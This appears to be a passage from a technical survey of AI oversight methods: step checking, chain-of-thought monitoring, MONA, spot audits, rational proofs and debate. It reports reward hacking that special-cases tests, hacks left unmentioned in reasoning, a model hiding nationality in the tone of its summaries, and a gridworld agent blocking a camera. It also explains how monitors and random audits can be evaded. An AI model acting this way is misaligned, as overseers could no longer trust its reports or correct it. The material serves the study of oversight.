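One response is to have a program check each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned step checker can be gamed, which brings back a problem that developers had removed by scoring final answers automatically. It replaces the learned checker with tests derived from the declared input and output types of each operation. These tests are hard to fool, but they cover only properties that can be stated formally. For example, a function with a special case for a leap-year date would pass a check that it takes a date and returns an amount of money.

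### Estimating step rewards from outcomes

Step labels are expensive, so it would be convenient to infer them from final results. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, learning from final results is not much harder statistically than learning from step labels. In the paper's model, each action has a true reward that depends on the situation and the action. Process data includes the reward for every step, while outcome data includes only the total for each attempt.

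Their method considers a list of candidate reward functions and picks the one whose step rewards best add up to the observed totals, judged by squared error. It then fills in the missing step rewards and trains as if people had supplied them. For any policy, the error in its estimated average reward is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(M/δ) / n).

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded attempts, M is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all steps, of how often the policy takes some action in some situation to how often the recorded attempts do. With everything else fixed, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee.

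Surprisingly, Jia and colleagues prove that a small C is enough, even when the data contains only totals and has poor coverage of complete sequences of actions. Suppose the recorded attempts chose between two actions by coin toss at each of 20 steps, and we want to evaluate a policy that always picks the first action. If earlier choices don't affect later situations, C is only 2, while the ratio for the complete sequence is 2²⁰, or more than a million. Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of process supervision in practice probably comes from shortcomings of current algorithms.

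The theorem is about how many examples it takes to learn a reward. It assumes that the data cover the relevant actions, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the outcome equals the sum of the true step rewards. Under the last assumption, outcome data and step data describe the same reward, so the same behaviours tie under both. If a careful reviewer would give F a total of 1 and T a total of 0, the outcome in the theorem's sense is also 1 for F and 0 for T. But scoring by the three passed tests gives 1 to both, and no amount of such data can distinguish F from T.

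Jia and colleagues also study a popular way of imitating step labels. An action's advantage under a policy is how much better the expected final result is after that action than after the policy's average choice in the same situation. They prove that rewarding each step by its advantage under any policy leads to the best behaviour as measured by the outcome, while using the expected final result itself as the step reward can lead to worse behaviour.

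For the billing bug, though, if the final result is whether the tests pass, a step towards special-casing them reliably leads to a pass and gets a good label. T therefore still does as well as F, even though the overseer receives a score for every step.

### Reasoning that the AI doesn't write down

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Process supervision could use this text as a record of the model's reasoning, but it may be incomplete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes testing whether a person can follow the text (legibility) and whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer (coverage). A chain of thought that passes both tests may still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

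Rewarding the text can make this worse. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that such training may make the text reflect the model's decisions less faithfully, though it might also teach safer reasoning and help with tasks whose results are hard to judge. Even if the reward depends only on the final answer, training answers to look good can still change the reasoning, because much of the same network usually produces both.

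Google measured the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Features associated with gaming the reward became 26 percent more common in the model's solutions, while words related to gaming became 61 percent less common in its reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. That share stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without visible reasoning, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the rise. In terms of the billing bug, the model moved from T towards D.

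D also becomes easier as models learn to reason without writing. An AI that can devise a special case only by working it out in text leaves evidence for the reviewer, so D may not be available to it at all. An AI that can do the same work internally can write whatever it likes. The evidence suggests that this ability is growing:

- Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for AISI that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.
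- The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives an example from the institute's tests. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.
- Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found at OpenAI that models do better without written reasoning if their base model predicts text more accurately. Some changes of architecture help too. Reinforcement learning can also make models better at controlling what their reasoning shows.

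Wang and colleagues call these abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence for the link with text prediction.

Process supervision can still use the AI's actions when its reasoning is hidden. The company can log which files the AI opened, which commands it ran and which lines it changed, whether or not the AI explains them. Hidden reasoning is most damaging when a behaviour can be recognised only by its purpose, such as when an AI chooses between several reasonable designs and picks the one that will be easiest to exploit later.

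### Rewarding each action by a forecast

The second kind of process supervision is meant for plans that the overseer might never recognise as harmful. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a version of it at Google DeepMind called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i to maximize the expected sum of the present reward and all later ones, rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T. Under MONA, training maximizes only

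rᵢ + aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The AI can still learn long plans, because the overseer can approve of an early step that will pay off later. But the foresight has to come from the overseer, who must give the approval without seeing what the action led to.

Suppose the company asks the AI to write its own tests for the billing software and then fix the bug. The overseer gives 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.7 for easy ones. The AI's code then passes 60 percent of the tests if they are thorough and all of them if they are easy, and the AI receives that fraction as its second reward. Easy tests lead to a total of 1.7 and thorough tests to 1.4, so ordinary training favours easy tests. MONA trains the first step only on that step's reward, so it favours thorough tests. This works even if the overseer doesn't realise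 that easy tests would make bad code look good.

Farquhar and colleagues call the easy-test strategy a multi-step reward hack, because it needs at least two steps that would not earn the high reward separately. They prove that when a MONA agent acts, it has an incentive to influence only the current situation and the current reward and approval. An agent under ordinary training also has an incentive to influence every later situation and reward.

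### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same rewards. The only difference was whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training produced simple tests and code that passed them. The model earned high measured rewards, but its code did poorly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA led to a lower measured reward but better code.

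The first-step score gave thorough tests no advantage over simple ones that were equally correct. MONA therefore removed the reward for simple tests without adding one for thorough tests, so the good result must have depended partly on the model's existing habits. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes an incentive to cheat but doesn't guarantee that the AI won't cheat.

The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The data was biased so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time.

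With ordinary training, the model learned to pass the applicant's nationality to itself through the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, the summary praised her low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of a maximum of 1. Under MONA, changing the nationality made no difference, and the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

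The monitor may not have caused the disguise. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, yet the model still hid the information in the tone. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third setting was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. A MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed to plan further ahead to succeed, but it still performed well without tampering at some planning horizons.

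### What MONA rules out

MONA can incentivize a plan only if each of its actions earns the highest immediate reward. This excludes any plan with a step that looks worse to the overseer than some alternative, however well the plan would turn out. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled experts at the time but later proved brilliant, and an AI trained by approval would probably never have found it.

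Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss on purpose. The score in Go is exact, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward is only a rough measure of what people want, a baffling plan that scores well may be brilliant or may be exploiting the measure, and the overseer can't tell which. Using MONA means giving up both kinds of plan. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct those systems' failures.

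The benefit disappears if approval depends on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval for each summary on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading it. The agent learned to slant its summaries so the frozen copy would respond to nationality, and the cheating returned. Step labels that developers compute from final outcomes have the same flaw, so MONA excludes them.

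Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce the approval. In the safest, overseers ask whether an action would help if they had to finish the task themselves, but this limits the AI to plans the overseers could carry out. A less strict way is to assume the AI will continue the task and forecast how useful the action will be. Overseers could also consult better forecasters, such as a prediction market. In the loan experiment, however, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and push up the approval without telling anyone why.

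MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could have written code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected outputs, which is T. If the step is rewarded for passing the tests, T earns the same reward as F under MONA, just as it does under ordinary training. To tell T from F, the company still needs someone who can distinguish a repair from a special case. The AI also has an incentive to make each action look better to that person than it is.

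Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and that it cannot do unacceptable harm on its own. For a very capable AI, this may mean very short steps, each needing its own approval.

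## Spot audits and payment by random check

Rewarding each action by a forecast still requires someone who can tell a real fix for the billing bug (F) from special-casing the tests (T). Such people are scarce and slow. A spot audit has them check only a fraction of cases and relies on a penalty to influence the AI's behaviour in the rest.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose the AI earns a reward of 1 whenever the three tests pass, and special-casing them gives it a private gain of 0.3 because it takes less work. A senior engineer reads one fix in ten, always recognises T, and imposes a penalty of P for it. F is then worth 1 to the AI, and T is worth

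1 + 0.3 − 0.1 × P

on average. With a penalty of 1, T is worth 1.2, so the AI does best by cheating. The two tie at a penalty of 3, and F is better above that. A penalty of 4, for example, reduces T to 0.9. Doing nothing (N) fails the tests and earns 0, so F is strictly optimal. In general, an audit deters cheating if

probability of an audit × penalty > gain from cheating.

A bonus for repairs that pass the audit works as well as a penalty of the same size for repairs that fail, because only the difference between the payment for passing and the payment for failing matters.

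The economics of law enforcement starts from the same comparison. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from their alternatives. If an offence brings in Y, the probability of conviction is p and the fine is f, its expected utility is

p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y).

An offender who cares only about average income expects Y − pf from an offence, where Y is the income from the offence, p is the probability of conviction and f is the fine. Halving the probability and doubling the fine leaves that amount unchanged. Police and courts cost money, but raising the fine need not, so Becker concludes that the cheapest policy against such offenders is to bring the probability of conviction close to zero and raise the fine to compensate.

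Becker doubts that real offenders are risk-neutral, as his simple case assumes. Estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States suggested that the chance of conviction usually mattered more than the size of the punishment, which in this model means that offenders enjoy risk. Judges and juries may also be unwilling to convict when punishments are very harsh. An AI trained on average reward fits Becker's simple case better than people do.

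### What a low audit rate costs

If penalties are unlimited, auditing a random fraction of cases, however small, can incentivize exactly the same behaviours as auditing all of them. Suppose a reward rule r makes some behaviour strictly optimal when the company audits every fix. If the company audits only a fraction q, it can pay r(x)/q for each audit report x and nothing for the other fixes. Each report then arrives q times as often and pays 1/q times as much, so every behaviour keeps its expected reward and the same one remains strictly optimal. A partial audit can't incentivize anything more than a full one, because its reports are a garbling of the full audit's.

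But if rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the largest possible reward gap is proportional to the audit rate. To outweigh a private gain of 0.3, the company would have to audit more than 30 percent of the fixes.

All this assumes that the AI can't tell which fixes the engineer will read. If it can, it could repair the bug in those and special-case the tests in the others. This would leave the same records as F, so no reward rule could make F strictly optimal. Even a partial clue can raise the penalty needed to deter cheating. Suppose the engineer reads 18 percent of the long fixes and 2 percent of the short ones, and half of the fixes are short. The average is still 10 percent, but the penalty now has to exceed 15 to deter cheating on short fixes.

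Auditors also make mistakes. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, extend the deterrence condition to cover them:

q · (1 − 2e) · (t − f) · penalty > gain from cheating.

Here t is the probability that an audit condemns bad work, f is the probability that it condemns good work, and e is the probability that the AI's work turns out the opposite of what the AI intended. If the engineer catches 80 percent of bad fixes and wrongly condemns 5 percent of good ones, and e is 10 percent, the penalty has to exceed 5 instead of 3.

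Very large penalties make doing nothing the AI's best option. An AI that sincerely tries to repair the bug still gets a bad verdict in 12.5 percent of audits, partly because some of its repairs are wrong and partly because the engineer makes mistakes. With a penalty of 100 and an audit rate of 10 percent, it loses 1.25 on average, which is more than the reward of 1 for passing the tests. The company would have to raise the reward for passing as well.

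### An auditor who needs a reason to audit

So far, the company has set the audit rate in advance. It can use a random number generator to choose which fixes to audit and pay the engineer to read them, but it still has to make sure the engineer does so.

This is known as the verifier's dilemma. *It Takes Two* (2024), which concerns payments to people who check computations for a blockchain, proves that full honesty can't be an equilibrium if checking takes any effort. When everyone else is honest, every proper check ends in "Success", so a verifier who reports "Success" without checking gets the same payment for less work. The company could avoid this problem by planting faulty fixes among the real ones, so that an engineer who approved everything unread would sometimes lose money.

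Agarwal and colleagues analyse what happens when the auditor decides how often to audit. This is an inspection game, a kind of problem the mathematician Melvin Dresher studied for arms control agreements at the RAND Corporation in 1962. In their version, a "solver" AI chooses how often to behave well and an "auditor" AI chooses how often to check. The solver gains *g* from misbehaving and suffers a penalty *P* if an audit catches it. The auditor gains *c* for a catch, loses *a* for every audit, and loses a further *m* if the audited work is good.

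No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium in this game, provided that P is larger than g and c is larger than a. If the solver always behaves well, the auditor saves money by not auditing. If the auditor never audits, the solver gains by cheating. Once the solver cheats, auditing pays again, and once the auditor always audits, the solver does better to behave. The only equilibrium is one in which both choose at random:

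- the solver behaves well with probability (c − a)/(c + m);
- the auditor audits with probability g/P.

For the billing bug, let g be 0.3 and P be 3. Suppose the auditor gains 1 for a catch, loses 0.1 for each audit, and loses another 0.2 if the audited work is good. In equilibrium, the auditor reads 10 percent of the fixes, and the AI special-cases the tests 25 percent of the time.

Each player's probability depends only on the other player's payoffs. Doubling the penalty to 6 therefore halves the audit rate but does not change how often the AI cheats. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 1990 paper by George Tsebelis titled *Penalty has no impact on crime*. To reduce cheating in this model, the company has to pay the auditor more for each catch. If that payment rises from 1 to 10, the AI cheats about 3 percent of the time.

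F is not strictly optimal in this equilibrium, because the AI would randomize between F and T only if both had the same expected payoff. If the audit rate is fixed at 10 percent, any penalty above 3 makes the payoffs unequal. If the auditor responds to incentives, a larger penalty leads to fewer audits until the payoffs are equal again.

Training also doesn't reliably settle at the equilibrium. Suppose the AI starts to cheat slightly more than 25 percent of the time. Auditing is now worthwhile, so the auditor raises its audit rate above 10 percent, and the AI begins to cheat less. The auditor keeps raising its rate until cheating has fallen back to 25 percent. By then the audit rate is well above 10 percent, so cheating continues to fall. Auditing is then no longer worthwhile, and the auditor starts lowering its rate, which eventually leads the AI to cheat more again. If both players adjust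 gradually in this way, they circle the equilibrium without approaching it.

Errors can produce a stable but expensive outcome. Under the error rates above, even a well-meaning AI gets a bad verdict in 12.5 percent of audits. If the auditor earns more than 2.2 for each bad verdict, these cases alone make it worthwhile to audit every fix. Any penalty above 0.5 is then enough to make the AI prefer F to T. But the company has to pay for all these audits, and the auditor's income comes entirely from honest mistakes and false alarms.

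Agarwal and colleagues also propose an arrangement that uses fewer resources and restores a fixed audit rate. An auditor AI flags suspected errors, and a judge that takes more resources to use reviews all the flagged answers plus a random share of the rest. The random choice comes after the first AI has answered and the auditor has flagged or passed its answers. If the judge finds an error that the auditor missed, both the answering AI and the auditor can lose reward, so the auditor can't gain by staying silent.

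In the billing bug example, suppose the judge has the same error rates as the engineer and reviews every flagged fix plus 10 percent of the unflagged ones. If the auditor flags 60 percent of bad fixes and 5 percent of good ones, the judge reviews 64 percent of the bad fixes and 14.5 percent of the good ones. A penalty of about 0.75 is then enough, whereas random audits alone require a penalty of 5. However, an auditor that flagged good work more often than bad could reverse the incentive, and the judge might be less accurate on the cases the auditor selects.

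### Changing the rewards during training

The company would most like the AI to behave well with hardly any auditing. This outcome is not an equilibrium, but AIs adjust gradually during training, so a developer might keep them near it by changing the rewards as they learn. Agarwal and colleagues tested this idea on a coding task.

The researchers used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The solver either wrote a program or abstained. The auditor saw the problem and the program, and either wrote one test that it expected the program to fail or abstained. The benchmark's tests then determined whether the program was correct. Each result had a value: 1 for a correct program that the auditor left alone, 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor caught, 0.1 if the solver abstained, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a wrong program that the auditor missed.

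A controller used these values to choose among eight sets of rewards for the two models. It trained the models on the chosen set for a while, measured the average value on separate problems, and chose again. It chose by Thompson sampling, which favours reward sets that have done well but keeps trying those whose performance is still uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues call a submitted program that fails its tests a hallucination. On 200 validation problems, the rate of hallucination among all samples changed as follows:

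| Training method | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Both models, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, adaptive rewards | 28.6% |

The adaptive method reduced hallucinations by 52 percent relative to the best alternative, the fixed default rewards. On 400 LiveCodeBench problems, its hallucination rate was 56.75 percent, which is 32 percent lower than the 84 percent rate of the model trained on fixed rewards of 0 or 1.

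Much of this improvement came from abstaining. On LiveCodeBench, the adaptive model solved fewer problems overall than the model with fixed rewards of 0 or 1. A model can easily achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver on its own with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, it abstained on all 400 problems. But the adaptive model chose fairly well when to abstain. When the researchers forced it to answer, it failed on 99 percent of the LiveCodeBench problems it would have skipped, compared with 85 percent of all problems.

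The fixed default rewards failed much as the inspection game predicts. Partway through training, the auditor was abstaining 99.7 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver's improvement, which left less to catch. That can't be the whole explanation, since the solver still got about 60 percent of the validation problems wrong. The default rewards also made abstaining the safe choice, because the auditor lost no points for abstaining on a wrong program but lost 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an unusable test.

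A fixed set of rewards that penalised silence might therefore have worked too. The controller could choose such sets, but the main comparison has no run that used one throughout. The controller's final estimates for its eight reward sets were also nearly identical. Each method had only one training run, and Agarwal and colleagues describe the experiments as an initial test. They also note that coding provides unusually clean feedback. Here the benchmark's tests provided a verdict that a company would normally need from its engineer.

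### Paying for an answer by checking one random case

In a spot audit, the engineer can tell whether the work was good, but a random check can make the truth strictly optimal even when the check is far too small to show whether the answer is right. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) introduced this idea. The prover sends an answer, and the verifier pays according to a rule that rewards the correct answer most on average.

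Their main example is a counting problem. A formula sets a condition on n variables, each of which is either true or false, so there are 2ⁿ possible assignments. The verifier wants to know how many of them satisfy the formula. Checking one assignment is quick, but with 300 variables there are more assignments than atoms in the observable universe. The protocol has three steps:

1. The prover reports a count. Dividing it by 2ⁿ gives a fraction r.
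2. The verifier picks one assignment at random and sets b to 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The verifier pays 1 − (r − b)², which is the Brier score plus 1.

The random assignment satisfies the formula with probability p, the true fraction of satisfying assignments. The prover is therefore forecasting whether the assignment will satisfy the formula, and because the Brier score is strictly proper, its expected payment is highest when r equals p. For example, three of the four possible assignments satisfy the formula "A or B". Reporting three earns 0.8125 on average, while reporting two or four earns 0.75.

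The prover doesn't have to supply any proof, and the verifier never finds out whether the count was right, so the verifier relies entirely on the prover wanting to be paid. Suppose the verifier only wants to know whether more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula. If the true fraction is p, an honest prover earns 1 − p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.76 whether p is 0.4 or 0.6. The answer is "no" at 0.4 and "yes" at 0.6, so even the exact average payment would not reveal which is true.

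Even an overseer with the complete code of the billing software couldn't tell which version to reward. The verifier here doesn't know which count is right either, but it can compute the Brier score without knowing, and that single rule works for every formula.

### The cost of a small lie

A report that is wrong by a fraction d lowers the expected payment by d². If the count is wrong by one, d is 1/2ⁿ and the loss is 4⁻ⁿ. With 20 variables, that is about 9 in 10 trillion. (Azar and Micali pay between 0 and 2 instead of between 0 and 1, which doubles the loss.)

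In *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018) warn that an honest prover may earn only a fraction of a cent more than a dishonest one. The gap grows in proportion to the budget, but to make a miscount of one cost the prover a single cent at n = 20, the verifier would have to offer payments of up to $11 billion.

No other score that stays between 0 and 1 and uses one random assignment can solve this. Let D be how much more the verifier pays when b is 1 than when b is 0. For two neighbouring counts, the loss from reporting the higher when the lower is true, plus the loss from the opposite error, equals 1/2ⁿ times the change in D from the lower report to the higher. D lies between −1 and 1, so it can rise by at most 2 over all 2ⁿ steps, and the average loss from a miscount of one is at most 4⁻ⁿ. The Brier score achieves this for every count.

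The AI loses more reward for larger lies. Suppose it must report the fraction of the 1,461 dates in a four-year cycle on which the billing software charges the right amount, and the company works out the correct charge for one random date by hand. If the special-cased software is right on three quarters of the dates, claiming that it always works lowers the AI's expected reward by about 0.06, while overstating the number of correct dates by one lowers it by about 0.0000005. As with any forecast, the AI would also need a separate reward for making the fraction high.

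But the verifier could catch large lies without paying anyone. It could try 10,000 random assignments and estimate the fraction to within about half a percentage point. It needs the prover only for greater accuracy than that, but a misreport of half a percentage point lowers the prover's expected payment by only 0.000025.

### One prover, several provers and the required gap

Azar and Micali also showed that by paying a prover for one message, a verifier can settle any problem in #P, the class of counting problems like the one above, or in PP, the class of yes-or-no questions about whether more than half of the cases meet a condition. Musatov and Potapov (2023), in *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs*, later showed that if the message is very short, with a length that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length, the protocol can settle exactly the problems in PP.

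With any fixed number of rounds, the problems a single prover can prove are exactly those in the counting hierarchy, where each level consists of majority questions about the answers to questions at the level below. When there are several rounds, the prover might lie early to set up more profitable questions later. Azar and Micali prevent this by shrinking the payments so quickly that everything the prover could gain later is worth less than the smallest loss from lying now. This makes the losses from lying in later rounds even smaller. With 20 variables, the smallest loss in the second round is below 10^-24.

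If the number of rounds can grow with the problem size, one paid prover reaches exactly PSPACE, the same class as an ordinary interactive proof, in which the verifier accepts or rejects. The gap, meaning the amount a prover loses by answering wrongly, can then be large, because the verifier can base payment on the result of an ordinary proof. Suppose an ordinary protocol always accepts a true "yes" and accepts a false one at most a third of the time. The verifier pays 1/2 for the answer "no". For "yes", it runs the protocol and pays 1 if the protocol accepts and 0 otherwise. On average, a prover loses 1/2 by wrongly answering "no" and at least 1/6 by wrongly answering "yes". Tiny gaps therefore result from limiting the number of rounds rather than from relying on payment.

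With several provers, the required gap does affect which problems the verifier can settle. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) studies provers who share the total payment and can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't talk to each other during the questioning. *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2017) studies provers who each maximize their own payment. Both papers state their results using an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any question from a given class in one step. In the table, the gap is the loss from leading the verifier to a wrong yes-or-no answer when the total payment is capped.

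| Required gap | Cooperating provers | Self-interested provers |
|---|---|---|
| At least a fixed amount | Polynomial time with a fixed number of NEXP questions | The same class |
| At least 1 divided by a polynomial | Polynomial time with NEXP questions, all chosen in advance | Polynomial time with NEXP questions that can depend on earlier answers |
| Any gap, even an exponentially small one | Exponential time with NP questions, all chosen in advance | The same class |

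Even the top row goes beyond NEXP, the limit for ordinary proofs with several provers. The payment of 1/2 for "no" is part of the reason, since it lets the verifier settle questions whose "no" answers have long proofs as well as those whose "yes" answers do. The size of the gap limits how many questions the verifier can ask, because it has to divide a fixed budget among them. If it needs the answers to a thousand questions, a lie about one of them may cost only about a thousandth of the budget.

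Cooperating provers can't reliably answer a chain of dependent questions, because they might lie about an early one to reach later ones that pay more. A self-interested prover who answers only the early question has no such incentive, because it gains nothing from what the others earn later.

If one prover's win is the other's loss, a verifier that can question them privately over many rounds can decide exactly the problems in EXP. Under standard assumptions, this is more than it can decide with one paid prover, but less than with cooperating or self-interested provers.

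A similar trade-off appears with much weaker verifiers. Chen and colleagues (2018) limit the verifier to a single round and to memory and randomness that grow logarithmically with the problem's length. If a wrong answer must reduce the prover's payment by at least 1/u, the protocol can solve the problems that a polynomial-time computer could solve with roughly u questions to an NP oracle, all chosen in advance. Even when this minimum loss is fixed, these include many optimization problems.

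An example from the 2017 paper shows how one prover can audit another. A verifier wants to know whether it is possible to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. The first prover gets $1 for answering "no". If it answers "yes", it must supply a colouring, and the second prover either approves the colouring or names a link whose ends match. The verifier looks only at those two points. The payments depend on the result:

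| Second prover's response | First prover gets | Second prover gets |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the colouring | $2 | $1 |
| Names a link whose ends match | $0 | $2 |
| Names a link whose ends differ | $2 | $0 |

The second prover earns most by approving a valid colouring and exposing an invalid one. Knowing this, the first prover earns $1 more by telling the truth than by lying in either case. A company could use the same payments for the billing bug. One AI would submit a fix, and another would earn more if it named a date on which the software still overcharges.

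However, Chen and colleagues assume that the provers can compute anything for free. Suppose instead that checking the colouring costs the second prover ten cents. The two provers are then in an inspection game again, because if the first always tells the truth, the second does best to approve everything without looking, and the first can then start submitting invalid colourings.

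## Complexity classes of debate and interactive proofs

Paid provers can settle a problem if some payment rule makes right answers the most profitable. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, applies the same test to any method of training an AI, generalizing the assumptions that Irving and colleagues made about debate. He assumes that the human overseer can solve anything in P, the AI has unlimited computing power, and training always finds an optimal model. The human may also consult the model during training, and each consultation counts as one step. A training proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a strategy under which every optimal model answers correctly.

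### Right answers as an incentivizable set

The human's strategy acts as a reward rule because it determines which answers training favours. Hubinger's definition groups behaviours by the answers they give and requires that some strategy make the correct group strictly better than every other group. Models that reach the correct answers by different methods may tie with one another, but any model that gets a question wrong must do worse.

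The human must use the same strategy for every question in a problem. Suppose the problem is to tell whether a given billing program ever charges the wrong amount. If the human could choose a new strategy for each program, one of "reward yes" and "reward no" would always work, and the definition would be trivial. A single strategy for all programs has to work for a human who doesn't know the answer, as the Brier score did in the counting protocol. The human must also be able to carry it out in polynomial time, which excludes reward rules that can be defined but that no overseer could apply.

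The human never has to confirm the answer, but Hubinger notes that the human can trust it only if the model is optimal. Without optimality, the human can rely only on answers that a polynomial-time algorithm could verify, and debate drops from PSPACE to NP.

### A game of "there exists" and "for all"

Suppose the company asks whether any change of at most ten lines would make its billing software charge the right amount on every date. The question has the form "there exists a change such that, for all dates, the charge is right". Alice argues for "yes" by proposing a change. Bob argues for "no" by naming a date, and the judge runs the changed software on that date and works out the correct charge. If a good change exists, Alice can propose it, and Bob can't name a date on which it fails. If none exists, Bob can name a date on which Alice's change fails, whatever she proposes. If her change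 only special-cases the tests (T), Bob can win by naming any date that the software still gets wrong.

Debaters alternate more often in longer debates. Suppose Alice chooses a, then Bob chooses b, then Alice chooses c, each either 0 or 1. Alice wins if at least one of a and b is 1, and b and c differ. She can always win by choosing a = 1 and then the opposite of b for c. If she had to choose c before Bob chose b, he could copy her choice and win. The order of the moves therefore changes who can force a win, although the judge looks at only three numbers in both versions.

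With n such choices there are 2ⁿ possible games, but each game has only n moves, a difference that Irving and colleagues emphasize. The reason for an answer may be the entire tree of arguments and counterarguments, which nobody could read, but a single path chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree.

This game can express every problem in PSPACE. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ possible memory states. Returning to an earlier state would make it loop forever, so a program that halts must do so within 2ᵐ steps. Suppose Alice claims that the program ends by printing "yes". She states the full contents of its memory at the halfway point, and Bob picks the half of the run that he says contains an error. They repeat this on the chosen half until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. This takes about 30 rounds for a run of a billion steps.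 If Alice's claim is false, at least one half always contains an error, and Bob can pick it. If her claim is true, she can state the true contents each time, so neither half contains an error.

Debate in this form can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins by trying all possible debates one after another, keeping only the current one in memory. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* credits the equivalence between debate and PSPACE to Chandra and Stockmeyer, who proved it in 1976.

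If the number of moves is fixed, debate reaches one level of what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy. Irving and colleagues match the levels to methods of machine learning:

| Moves | Form of the question | Class | Analogue in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The judge decides alone | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | There exists x | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | There exists x such that for all y | Second level | Two-round games |
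| n (fixed) | n alternating choices | nth level | n-round games |
| Growing polynomially with the question | Polynomially many alternating choices | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

Nobody has proved that each additional move enlarges the class of problems a debate can decide. If P equalled NP, debates with any fixed number of moves could decide only the problems in P.

### What a lie costs in debate

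Debate can also settle counting problems, as paid provers do. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below some large number. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are below 8 and how many are from 8 to 15. The true figures are four and two, so at least one of hers is wrong. If she says four and three, Bob challenges the upper half. She might then claim one prime from 8 to 11, which is right, and two from 12 to 15, which is wrong because only 13 is prime. Bob keeps challenging the false figure until Alice has to defend 12, 14 or 15 as a prime, and the judge rejects it. The judge only has to add small numbers and test one number at the end.

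Under payment by random check, a miscount of one barely reduces the prover's expected payment, but in debate it loses the whole game. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer, both debaters choose which answer to defend, a win pays 1, and they get 1/2 each if they agree. With perfect play in the argument that follows, a truthful debater earns 1/2 against a truthful opponent and 1 against a liar, while a liar earns 0 against a truthful opponent and 1/2 against another liar. Telling the truth therefore earns 1/2 more whatever the opponent answers, and this gap doesn't shrink as the question gets longer.

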